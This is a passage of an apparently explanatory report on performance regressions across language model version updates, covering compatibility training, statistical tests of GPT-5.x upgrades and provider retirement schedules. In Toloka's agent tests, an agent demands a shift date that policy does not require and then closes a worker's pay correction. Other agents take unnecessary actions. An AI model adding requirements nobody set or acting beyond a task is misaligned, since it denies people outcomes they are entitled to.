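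The researchers also tested conversation summaries, which have no single right answer. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with a human-written one and counted any fall in the score as a negative flip. By this strict standard, an ordinary update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 made 55% of the summaries worse, and MUSCLE reduced the figure to 40%.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and have at most seven billion parameters. All the updates kept the same way of dividing text into tokens. Meta's next update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, changed it, so MUSCLE would first need a way to match the two vocabularies.

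### Predicting which answers will get worse

Some recent work looks for negative flips after training instead of trying to prevent them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, August 2026) examines whether a developer can tell which of a new model's answers are likely to be negative flips. It also cites a new training method against negative flips by Ricci and colleagues (2026), and a proposal by Cacioli (2026) to measure changes by asking each model the same question several times.

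They compared five pairs of models: Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Mistral v0.2 and v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 and Gemma 2. All have between seven and nine billion parameters and publicly available weights, and the newest came out in April 2025. Their flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one gets wrong, which equals 1 minus the compatibility score. It is therefore higher than the NFR for the same update.

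| Benchmark | Task | Old correct answers lost | Most useful signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 25–29% | New model's confidence |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, very hard | 29–47% | New model's confidence |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3–24% | New model's confidence |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 5–55% | Change in probabilities, for three of five updates |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 10–25% | Change in probabilities, most often |
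| MBPP | Writing code | 10–14% | Change in probabilities, most often |

Updated models often lost a large share of their predecessors' correct answers even when the average score barely changed. Llama 3.1 scored within a percentage point of Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro but got 29% of the questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly wrong. Some of the lost answers will have been lucky guesses, especially on GPQA, where the models did little better than chance.

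A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. In multiple-choice tests, low confidence was a good sign that an answer had flipped. In a random pair of MMLU-Pro questions, one flipped and one not, the new model was less confident about the flipped one 82–85% of the time. Confidence was a weaker signal for code, because a program can look normal and still fail when run. For code, it often helped to compare the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text. No signal worked best for every task or update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

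These tests covered only questions that the old model had answered correctly. In normal use, nobody knows which questions those are. When Sheng and Lu included every MMLU-Pro question, the success rate of the confidence signal dropped to 59–63%, where 50% is guessing. This is probably because low confidence also marks questions that both models get wrong, and returning to the old model doesn't help with those.

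They then tried selective fallback, in which the new model answers most requests and the old one answers the riskiest 10%. Sending a random 10% to the old model would catch about 10% of the negative flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips caught using confidence | Flips caught by comparing the two models | Effect of the comparison on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
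| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | None |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Fallback repairs some negative flips but also brings back old mistakes, because it sends the old model some requests that the new model would have answered correctly. In these three tests, only the Gemma update gained clearly from comparing the models. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gain of 1.8 points amounts to three problems. Sheng and Lu also selected the signals after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, which is all that its results support.

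All of this requires keeping the old model available. If the developer uses the new model's confidence, the old model needs to handle only a tenth of the requests. Comparing the two models' probabilities requires running the old model on every request, which removes much of the saving from retiring it. Both signals also depend on internal data that companies don't usually reveal through an API, so anyone studying negative flips in commercial models mostly has to compare the models' answers.

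A customer who already knows what the new model gets wrong can use a simpler fallback. The bookkeeper could send the affected invoices to a pinned snapshot of the old model and everything else to the new one. This needs no prediction, but it stops working when the old model is shut down.

### Does imitation hold the new model back?

The main objection to training for compatibility is that a new model that imitates the old one may inherit its faults or improve more slowly. The results for focal distillation partly support this objection. The method works well only if the new model also imitates the old one's wrong answers, and in every test in the table above it led to a higher error rate than ordinary training. The problem was worst in the Phi 1 update, where the old model solved 3.4% of the mathematics problems. Imitating it lowered the new model's accuracy by three points and prevented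 almost no new mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues question whether compatibility is desirable in such a case. They also warn that their method could pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test whether it does.

Other results suggest that reducing flips does not always lower accuracy. Ensembles reduced both flips and errors. Averaging weights usually kept accuracy close to that of ordinary retraining, and MUSCLE raised accuracy by more than six points in its best case.

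Most of the difference comes from the gap in quality between the two models. When they are about equally good, many flips happen by chance in training, and the new model can learn from the old one. A much better new model makes fewer new mistakes to begin with, and more of what it could copy from the old model is wrong. Compatibility training therefore looks most promising for small, frequent updates and least promising for a major new generation of models.

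It is not established whether any provider trains frontier models, the most capable of their time, this way. Researchers at Amazon and Apple developed several of the methods, but their papers report experiments, not use in products. A general chatbot would also be harder to train this way, because focal distillation requires knowing whether the old model's answer was right, and there is no answer key for requests such as a condolence letter or job advice.

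## Gains and losses inside three upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) looked for regressions in upgrades between three commercial OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times per question, and found that every upgrade made some answers reliably better and others reliably worse. An earlier dispute over GPT-4 shows that such comparisons can easily mislead.

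### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. It also answered fewer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code, but it got better at questions that require several facts. GPT-3.5 got better at judging primes and worse at the questions that require several facts.

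James Zou, one of the paper's authors, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. Some readers, however, took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was in decline.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that developers don't repeat. Later training, called fine-tuning, strongly affects how the model responds to a given prompt. A model may therefore still be able to do a task but no longer do it in response to a prompt that used to work.

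TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that all 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so a change in the model's guesses looked like a sharp decline in its mathematical ability. The decline disappeared when the models were tested on 500 composite numbers.

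This explanation doesn't fully account for the figures in the paper's abstract. A model that nearly always answered "composite" would score close to zero on a set of primes, so the 51% must come from a set that also contained composites. On any such set, if one model always answers "prime" and another always answers "composite", their accuracies add up to 100%. The reported figures add up to 135%, so at least one version did better than it would have by giving the same answer every time.

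The code test had a different weakness. The newsletter article *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* points out that the test recorded whether the code ran, not whether it did what the prompt asked. Code that fails because of its formatting may otherwise be correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in slides from October 2023 that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. A loss that users can undo by rewording a prompt is less serious than a permanent one, but until somebody notices it and finds the new wording, the application fails just as it would if the capability had gone. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had become worse, but still asked how developers could build dependable software on a platform that changed without documentation (Willison, 2023).

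*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues later tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Separating a regression from chance

Even with a fair choice of questions, one answer from each version isn't enough to identify a negative flip. Suppose both versions get a question right 60% of the time. If a tester asks each version once, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the old one is right and the new one is wrong. The question then looks like a negative flip, although accuracy on it hasn't changed.

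Xu and Wu used 500 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, and 100 competition problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH. They also used the 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether a reply follows precise instructions. They changed no setting except the model's name, as a developer might when upgrading an application. They collected 135,000 answers between 30 July and 13 August 2026.

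For each question, they compared two models with Fisher's exact test. Given the total number of right answers, the test calculates how likely two equally good models would be to split them at least as unevenly by chance. If one model got 45 out of 50 right and the other 25 out of 50, this probability, the p-value, is less than 1 in 10,000. If each model answered only once, and one was right and the other wrong, the p-value is 1 because the only other possible split is just as uneven, so this test can never establish a regression from a single answer per model.

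Testing hundreds of questions creates another problem. With a cut-off of 5% and 500 questions on which nothing had changed, up to about 25 could look like changes by chance. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *k* for which

p-value at rank *k* ≤ 5% × *k* ÷ number of questions

The procedure flags every question up to that rank. If 50 out of 500 questions qualify, for example, the cut-off for the 50th is 0.5%. This is meant to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the flagged questions, on average.

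Xu and Wu also required the share of right answers to move by at least 20 percentage points, or 10 answers out of 50, before they counted a question as reliably improved or regressed. They classed a question as practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within 20 points in either direction. The rest were inconclusive, and some of those may reflect real but smaller changes.

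To check the whole procedure, they pooled two models' 100 answers to each question, randomly split them into two groups of 50 and repeated the analysis. Any change in the shuffled answers had to be a false alarm. They did this 1,000 times for each upgrade and test, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced no false alarms.

Shuffling can't show whether OpenAI altered a model or its servers during the study. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 6 August without changing the model's name. But the study used the API, where OpenAI lists gpt-5.6-sol as a fixed snapshot, so the update should not have affected the results.

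Xu and Wu also drew one answer per model at random to see what a tester who asked only once would have found. Across all the upgrades and tests, these single answers changed from right to wrong 175 times, but only 87 of those changes were on questions that the full analysis classed as reliably regressed. The full analysis found 202 regressions, and 115 of them, more than half, did not appear in the single answers. A developer working from the single answers would also have spent about half the effort on questions with no established regression.

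### Gains and losses in every comparison

The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, and the share of questions that reliably improved or regressed. The figures for the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol are based on the same answers as those for the other two upgrades, so they aren't independent evidence.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
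|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
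| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All three averages rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 25 knowledge questions, 6 mathematics problems and 25 instruction prompts. The mathematics and instruction averages fell from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but Sol did reliably better on 9 problems and 20 prompts. A developer who refused this upgrade because of the lower averages would have given up those improvements. Accepting every upgrade with a higher average would have meant reliably worse results on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions.

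Setting the minimum shift at 20 points makes little difference to the overall pattern. With a minimum of 25 points, the regressions from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 drop to 4.6%, 3.0% and 7.3%. The mathematics figures are the least certain because each percentage point in them is a single problem.

Some changes undid earlier ones. In mathematics, 23% of the problems changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15% between GPT-5.4 and Sol. A developer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have faced fewer changes than one who adopted every release, but would have gone without GPT-5.5's better performance in mathematics in the meantime.

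The knowledge test also gives some idea of which users might gain or lose. The average score rose by 2.3 points with GPT-5.5, but accuracy on the 57 medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%, before rising to 74.4% with Sol. Accuracy on the 135 engineering questions rose from 66.5% to 70.3% with GPT-5.5 and stayed the same with Sol. These groups are small, and Xu and Wu didn't test whether the differences between subjects could be due to chance. If the pattern held in real use, engineers would have benefited from switching to GPT-5.5, but doctors would have had reason to keep GPT-5.4 until Sol was available.

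### Strict and loose scoring

In the instruction test, a program checks whether each reply does what the prompt asked. For the strict score, it checks the reply exactly as it arrived. For the loose score, it checks again after standardizing some of the surface formatting, so small departures from the required form don't count against the reply. Xu and Wu used strict scores for their main results. The loose scores below are their strict scores plus the differences they report.

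| Model | Strict score | Loose score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 69.7% | 5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 69.7% | 9.0 points |

Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. Out of 15,000 replies, the number that failed only on formatting rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number that broke the instructions in some other way hardly changed, from 4,528 to 4,534.

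Whether this is a regression depends on who or what receives the reply. A person may not notice a stray symbol, but a program that extracts an order number from the reply may fail. For that program's owner, Sol is worse than GPT-5.5 even if it interprets the instructions equally well.

This kind of loss is often easier to fix than a wrong answer. The developer can add a step that cleans up each reply before the program reads it, roughly as is done when computing the loose score. That only works if the developer knows which formatting has changed and someone still maintains the application.

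The result is similar to what Narayanan and Kapoor argued about GPT-4. Sol seems to have kept most of GPT-5.5's ability to follow the instructions but expressed its answers differently. Xu and Wu used the same prompts for every model, so they measured what a developer gets by changing only the model's name. Rewording the prompts for Sol might have recovered some of the losses.

### How far the percentages apply

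The percentages come from tests chosen because the models still had room to improve or get worse on them. Xu and Wu first tried 30 questions from each of 11 possible tests and looked for questions that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. Among the tests where at least 35% of the questions met that condition, they chose the one with the highest share in each category. They then drew the knowledge and mathematics questions at random, whether or not they met that condition, and used every instruction prompt.

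This is a sensible way to find changes, because a question that every model always gets right can't reveal a difference between them. But it makes the results a poor guide to easy work. Between 43% and 70% of the trial questions in the chosen tests were in doubt, compared with only 2 out of 30 in MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test. A similar study of MMLU-Pro would probably have found fewer reliable changes.

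The percentages also don't measure how many users end up worse off, because some people, like the bookkeeper with the invoices, mostly send one kind of request. The study covers only one company's models, at one level of reasoning.

Xu and Wu suggest that organizations use the paper's regression rates as a reference when designing their own tests. For the reasons above, the paper's method is more useful to organizations than its rates. A firm that uses the model to sort support emails could run a few hundred old emails through both versions, many times each, and count the changes.

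### Regressions in office work

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (2026) describes a comparison closer to what companies do with these models. The models worked as agents, which take actions with software tools instead of only writing replies. In each of 711 tasks, the agent had to read records and company policies, then update a database. It succeeded only if the final database exactly matched one that experts had prepared. Each model tried every task five times.

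Toloka has a commercial interest in the outcome. It runs a private platform for testing models, which it presents as useful to AI labs and to the businesses that use their products. A finding that public benchmarks miss important regressions helps make the case for such a platform.

At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 succeeded 65.7% of the time and Sol, a GPT-5.6 model, 62.0%, a drop of 3.7 points. At a higher setting, the drop was 4.0 points. Terra, another GPT-5.6 model, scored 8.7 points below GPT-5.5 at medium effort and 6.7 points below it at the higher setting. The earlier upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 had raised the success rate by 3.0 points at medium effort.

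Toloka then looked for tasks that one model completed in at least four out of five attempts and the other in one at most. Across the four comparisons, it found 123 regressions and 30 improvements of this size. In one regression, the agent had to cancel a trip and refund the customer. GPT-5.6 correctly worked out that $35 of the $697 charge was not refundable, but refunded the full $697. In another, a warehouse worker reported missing pay but couldn't remember the date of the shift. The policy didn't require a date, and GPT-5.5 submitted the correction. GPT-5.6 asked for the date, then closed the request without submitting anything. The cases were simulated, but in a real company the second error would have hurt a worker who had no say in which model the employer used.

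The most common faults were unnecessary actions, such as creating a duplicate ticket, and wrong values entered in the right place. Toloka says these made up about two-thirds of the 123 regressions, though its own counts give 56% to 60%. Toloka used another AI model, Claude Sonnet, to classify the cases, and the reviewer could see which model had produced each result. The classifications are therefore less certain than the scores.

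Sol's losses also varied with difficulty. Toloka divided the tasks into five groups by how often other models completed them. Sol scored 7.9 and 5.4 points lower than GPT-5.5 on two of the three middle groups, 1.3 points lower on the easiest group, and about the same on the hardest. This fits the expectation that reliable changes are less common on easy tasks.

OpenAI promised developers stronger performance from agents with minimal changes to the software around them, and other tests did show gains. By Toloka's own count, the newer model, Sol, beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests. Toloka's explanation is that many of those tests reward finding a solution, while its own tasks also penalize any database change beyond the required ones. Companies that only need the work done might therefore have more reason to prefer Sol than companies that have to keep exact records.

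Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and it acknowledges that hidden changes in how OpenAI served the models could explain some of the difference. Xu and Wu collected all their answers within about two weeks, which left less time for such changes. They also found losses between GPT-5.5 and Sol on two of their three tests, so Toloka's result is less likely to come only from its timing or choice of tasks.

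### Average use and heavy use

Averages can also hide differences in usage. According to Xu and Wu, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote in a post on 29 July 2026 that before launching Sol, the team had focused on average and median usage and had missed cases in which usage was much higher. Xu and Wu cite the post alongside their argument about accuracy, but it was about usage quotas, which limit how much subscribers can use the models.

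The quotas had been a problem since Sol's launch earlier that month. Some subscribers complained that Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, used up their allowance much faster than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the new models needed up to 54% fewer tokens for agentic coding. In *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5*, a developer named Schmalbach compared two 14-day periods and found that his average session had grown from 7.3 million to 16.5 million tokens. His work differed between the two periods, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

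Xu and Wu's own data show that looking only at a typical request can miss such differences. On the instruction test, the median number of tokens per request rose by 13% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but the 95th percentile, which only the longest 5% of requests exceed, rose by 68%. On the knowledge test, both figures fell. A subscriber who asks short, factual questions could therefore use less of the allowance after the upgrade, while one who sends long lists of instructions could run out sooner.

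OpenAI reset the limits twice in one day while it worked on the problem. On 12 July, Sottiaux announced that OpenAI was temporarily removing the five-hour usage limit for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers and making Sol more efficient (quoted in Willison, 2026).

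## Version pinning and retirement schedules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

If a developer's tests show that a new model does worse on their work, they can pin the old one, but only until its shutdown date. How long they have depends on how much notice the provider has promised and how much it actually gives.

### Snapshots, aliases and "latest" names

An alias can move to a newer snapshot, as gpt-realtime-mini did, but it may also stop working when the snapshot it points to is shut down. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who had pinned GPT-5 mini asked whether the general name gpt-5-mini would keep working after the snapshot's shutdown. Another user replied that the short name only points to the dated model. OpenAI's list of retirements included only the snapshot in August 2026, but by November OpenAI had added the alias with the same shutdown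 date. Anthropic states that the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes its undated name.

Model names that end in "latest" are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI introduced chat-latest in May 2026 as a pointer to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT, and updated it in June, August and October. By August, the rule for choosing the model had also changed, and chat-latest pointed to the latest model available to ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI suggests using chat-latest to try improvements and recommends other models for applications in regular use. Its changelog calls chat-latest a "snapshot", which is confusing because the term usually means a fixed version.

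Pinning keeps the trained model fixed, but the software around it can still change. When OpenAI repaired the image fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, results changed for developers who had changed nothing. Neither name refers to a dated snapshot, but a repair to software that several models share could change a dated snapshot's results in the same way.

The end date of a pinned model also depends on who runs it. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. According to an answer on Microsoft's help site, Microsoft Learn, standard Azure deployments of the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o ended on 31 March 2026, and several other kinds of deployment had until 1 October. OpenAI's own API is due to keep the same snapshot until 14 January 2027. Amazon and Google also set their own retirement dates for the Claude models that run on services they manage.

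### The written promises

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models. The minimum is three months for image generation models and specialized variants, such as those for chat, coding or research. Preview models, which OpenAI offers before general release, may get as little as two weeks' notice, and OpenAI advises against building critical applications on them unless the developer can move to another model quickly.

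Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Deprecations* to give "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases. By November, it had removed that sentence.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models and lists no safety exception. It also publishes a tentative date for each active model, before which it does not plan to retire it. Together, the two terms give:

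earliest retirement = the later of the "not sooner than" date and 60 days after the announcement

In early December 2026, a developer who chose Claude Sonnet 5.5 could count on having it for nearly ten months, until at least 28 September 2027. A developer using Claude Haiku 4.5 could count on only 60 days. Anthropic had not announced that model's retirement, but the earliest date for it, 15 October, had passed. Under OpenAI's rule, both developers would have had six months. Anthropic's terms are therefore better than OpenAI's for developers adopting a new model, but worse for those who still depend on an old one.

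Google's list also gives only the earliest date on which each model could be retired, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a summary of the three providers' schedules. When TecAdmin compiled the summary on 13 November, several of Google's preview voice models had an earliest date four days away. Developers can use these dates to see when the risk begins, but they need a separate announcement to know when a model will stop.

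Of the three companies, only OpenAI offers a way to keep using a model after shutdown, at least according to OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms and TecAdmin's summary. In some cases, a developer may be able to arrange dedicated capacity (computing power reserved for that customer) through OpenAI's sales team. This partly answers the objection that keeping an old model takes capacity from everyone else, because the customer who wants the model pays for it. But OpenAI does not guarantee the option or list a price with its retirement terms, and a small firm may not be able to afford it.

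### The notice that developers got

The table compares the promises with retirements that the two companies announced in 2026.

| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Days | Written minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 182 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 182 | 3 months |
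| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | 6 months |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 92 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | 60 days |

Users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got half the minimum notice for generally available models, while users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialized coding model, got twice the minimum for that type. OpenAI's list of retirements gives no reason for the shorter period, and its changelog has no entry for the announcement. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article for people who run websites, also notes the difference and the lack of a reason. OpenAI may have relied on its safety or compliance exception, or it may have put these models in a different class. Without an explanation,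 we can't call the short notice a breach of OpenAI's policy, and developers can't tell whether the model they use now could be retired on similarly short notice.

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said there were no changes to the API "at this time", which left open a later API retirement. On a support page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI promised advance notice of any such retirement but did not say how long the notice would be.

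The last weeks before the GPT-4o shutdown fall over Christmas and New Year, when many firms have fewer staff to test a replacement. Finding every use of the old model also takes time. Digital Matters points out that website plugins often store the model's name in a database, so a developer who searches only the code can miss it.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Luna costs less per token than any of them, but it reasons before it answers unless the developer changes this default. Digital Matters warns that the default can slow replies, increase costs and, in older plugins, break function calling, which lets a model have a program carry out an action.

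In another forum thread, *Is GPT 4.1 Mini API getting retired?*, a developer argued that games, simulations and workflow software need models that are fast, literal and predictable, and that reasoning models can't simply replace them. Developers can turn off Luna's reasoning, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). That may solve the speed problem, but each developer still has to test whether Luna then follows instructions as closely as GPT-4.1 mini did.

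Anthropic met its minimum notice period in every retirement on its list, but it now rarely gives more. Users of Claude 2 had 181 days' notice in 2025, and users of Claude Opus 3 had 189. The six announcements from December 2025 to November 2026 all gave between 60 and 62 days. In mid-November, Anthropic still listed Claude Opus 4.5 as active and said it would retire no sooner than 24 November. On 23 November, it announced that the model would retire on 22 January. Developers who started preparing as the earliest possible date approached had more time than those who waited for the announcement.

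### When the terms or the list change

A provider may change its retirement policy after a developer has chosen a model. In June 2026, OpenAI gave users of the image model GPT-Image-1.5 about six months' notice. In August, its three-month notice category covered only specialized variants, so a developer who adopted GPT-Image-2 that summer could reasonably have expected about six months as well. By mid-November, OpenAI had added image generation models to the three-month category, and GPT-Image-2 users got three months' notice.

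Lists of retirements can also contain mistakes. *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about a large batch of retirements that OpenAI announced in April 2026, includes a correction that one model, text-embedding-3-small, was not being retired. Users in the thread also saw an older text-to-speech snapshot disappear from OpenAI's list and then return. Some still wanted that snapshot because they found its successor followed instructions badly. In August, OpenAI listed the older snapshot among the models it had shut down on 23 July, but the November list shows it as available until 6 January 2027. A developer who rushed to replace it by July may have done so six months early.

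Developers who follow the provider's advice may still have to move again soon. In September 2025, OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 to users of three GPT-4 snapshots that it planned to shut down on 26 March 2026. It suggested GPT-4.1 for tasks that need quick answers and no reasoning. OpenAI then set shutdown dates for both replacements. A developer who moved at the March deadline had less than ten months left on GPT-4.1, or less than nine on GPT-5.

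Pinning a model version replaces unplanned changes with occasional compulsory ones. The developer knows the date in advance and can compare the two models before then. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are using a model that is about to retire, although Anthropic tells those who use Claude through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. OpenAI also includes a shutdown date in the model information that programs can request, so developers can set up automatic warnings. These notices go to developers, and the people who use their applications may not be told about the change.

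### An error message or a different model

A request for a model that OpenAI or Anthropic has shut down fails, which at least alerts the developer.

TecAdmin reports that Google, by contrast, redirects requests for some models from 1 December 2026. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Applications keep running without code changes, but their answers, speed and costs can change.

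Whether redirection or an error is better depends on the application. Redirection suits a small website that uses a model to suggest titles for blog posts and that nobody has maintained for a year, because the site keeps running and a slightly different title does little harm. But the bookkeeper from the earlier example would be better off with an error than with wrong amounts that nobody notices.

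A provider could reduce this risk by letting each developer choose in advance whether requests for a retired model return an error or are redirected to another model. It could also mark every redirected reply in a way that programs can detect, so that an application with strict requirements could stop automatically.

In May 2025, Google reportedly began redirecting requests for a dated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer version. If that account is right, even a dated name did not guarantee a fixed version, and developers who had pinned the preview lost the old behaviour without receiving an error.

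### Fine-tuned models

Some developers fine-tune a provider's model on their own examples, so that it learns a house style or a particular way of sorting documents. The fine-tuned model is private to the developer, but it still depends on the provider's base model.

OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models, so customers who have fine-tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 will lose their versions on 14 January 2027. OpenAI used to give owners of fine-tuned models more time. In November 2023, it announced that it would retire a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but exempted models that customers had already fine-tuned from that version. The base model shut down in September 2024, and OpenAI later set 23 October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave their owners about two more years than users of the base model.

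Customers are also now less able to train a replacement. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026 and to inactive ones in July. Existing customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027, eight days before the GPT-4o shutdown. A firm can keep its training examples, but it will have to use them differently, for instance by including a few in each request, or take them to another provider.

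In the April thread, one developer objected in particular to losing fine-tuned models that people had spent a lot of time adjusting. OpenAI's email had said it was retiring the models to improve reliability and to make choosing a model simpler. The developer thought neither reason was good enough. Making the choice simpler does little for someone who has already chosen a model and trained it for one job.

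Anthropic's retirement terms contain no separate rule for fine-tuned models, and TecAdmin's summary of Google's schedule doesn't mention them.

### Moving from GPT-5 mini to GPT-6.1 Terra

GPT-5 mini is a small, cheap model suited to simple, high-volume work. OpenAI gave its users the full six months' notice but changed the recommended replacement during that period, as it did for GPT-5.

| When | Replacement for GPT-5 | Replacement for GPT-5 mini |
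|---|---|---|
| At first | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra |

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, only 46 days before the shutdown of GPT-5 mini. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Terra in August could still move to it, but would need to test again before choosing GPT-6.1 Terra, the newest recommendation. Xu and Wu found that each upgrade can cause new losses, so a good result with one successor does not carry over to the next.

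Moving to GPT-6.1 Terra can require code changes. According to TecAdmin, Terra lacks GPT-5's "minimal" reasoning setting, so programs that use it have to switch to "none" or "low". Terra also supports tool calling only through OpenAI's Responses API, so programs that call tools through the older Chat Completions interface have to change how they format requests and read replies.

The price may matter more than the code. The developer who asked about the alias ran large numbers of cheap classification requests and worried that even GPT-5.4 mini would cost too much. Suppose a firm sorts a million support messages a month, each using 500 input tokens and 50 output tokens. The table uses prices TecAdmin took from OpenAI's price list on 1 December 2026.

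| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 | $2.00 | $225 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | $750 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $75 |

The recommended replacement more than triples the firm's bill, while Luna cuts it by two-thirds. The calculation assumes that all three models use the same number of tokens, but they may reason for different lengths of time, which would change the cost. TecAdmin suggests that developers with this kind of work try Luna first. If Luna sorts the messages as accurately as GPT-5 mini, the forced move saves the firm money. Otherwise, the firm has to pay for Terra, accept more mistakes or look for another provider.

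The long notice period helped, because with only 60 days GPT-5 mini would have shut down on 10 August, before either GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Terra existed. Users who waited had better options but less time to test them.

OpenAI advises developers to send typical requests to both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. They can do this only while the old model is still available. A firm that misses the deadline can test the new model against the right answers, if it has them, but it can't find out which messages GPT-5 mini used to sort correctly unless it saved that model's replies.

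## What happened to open-source applications when their model was retired

In a paper published in September 2026, a researcher studied how public software projects moved away from models and other services that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. An estimated 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown date, and the median migration came 39 days after it.

### From 22,555 changes to 5,139 matches

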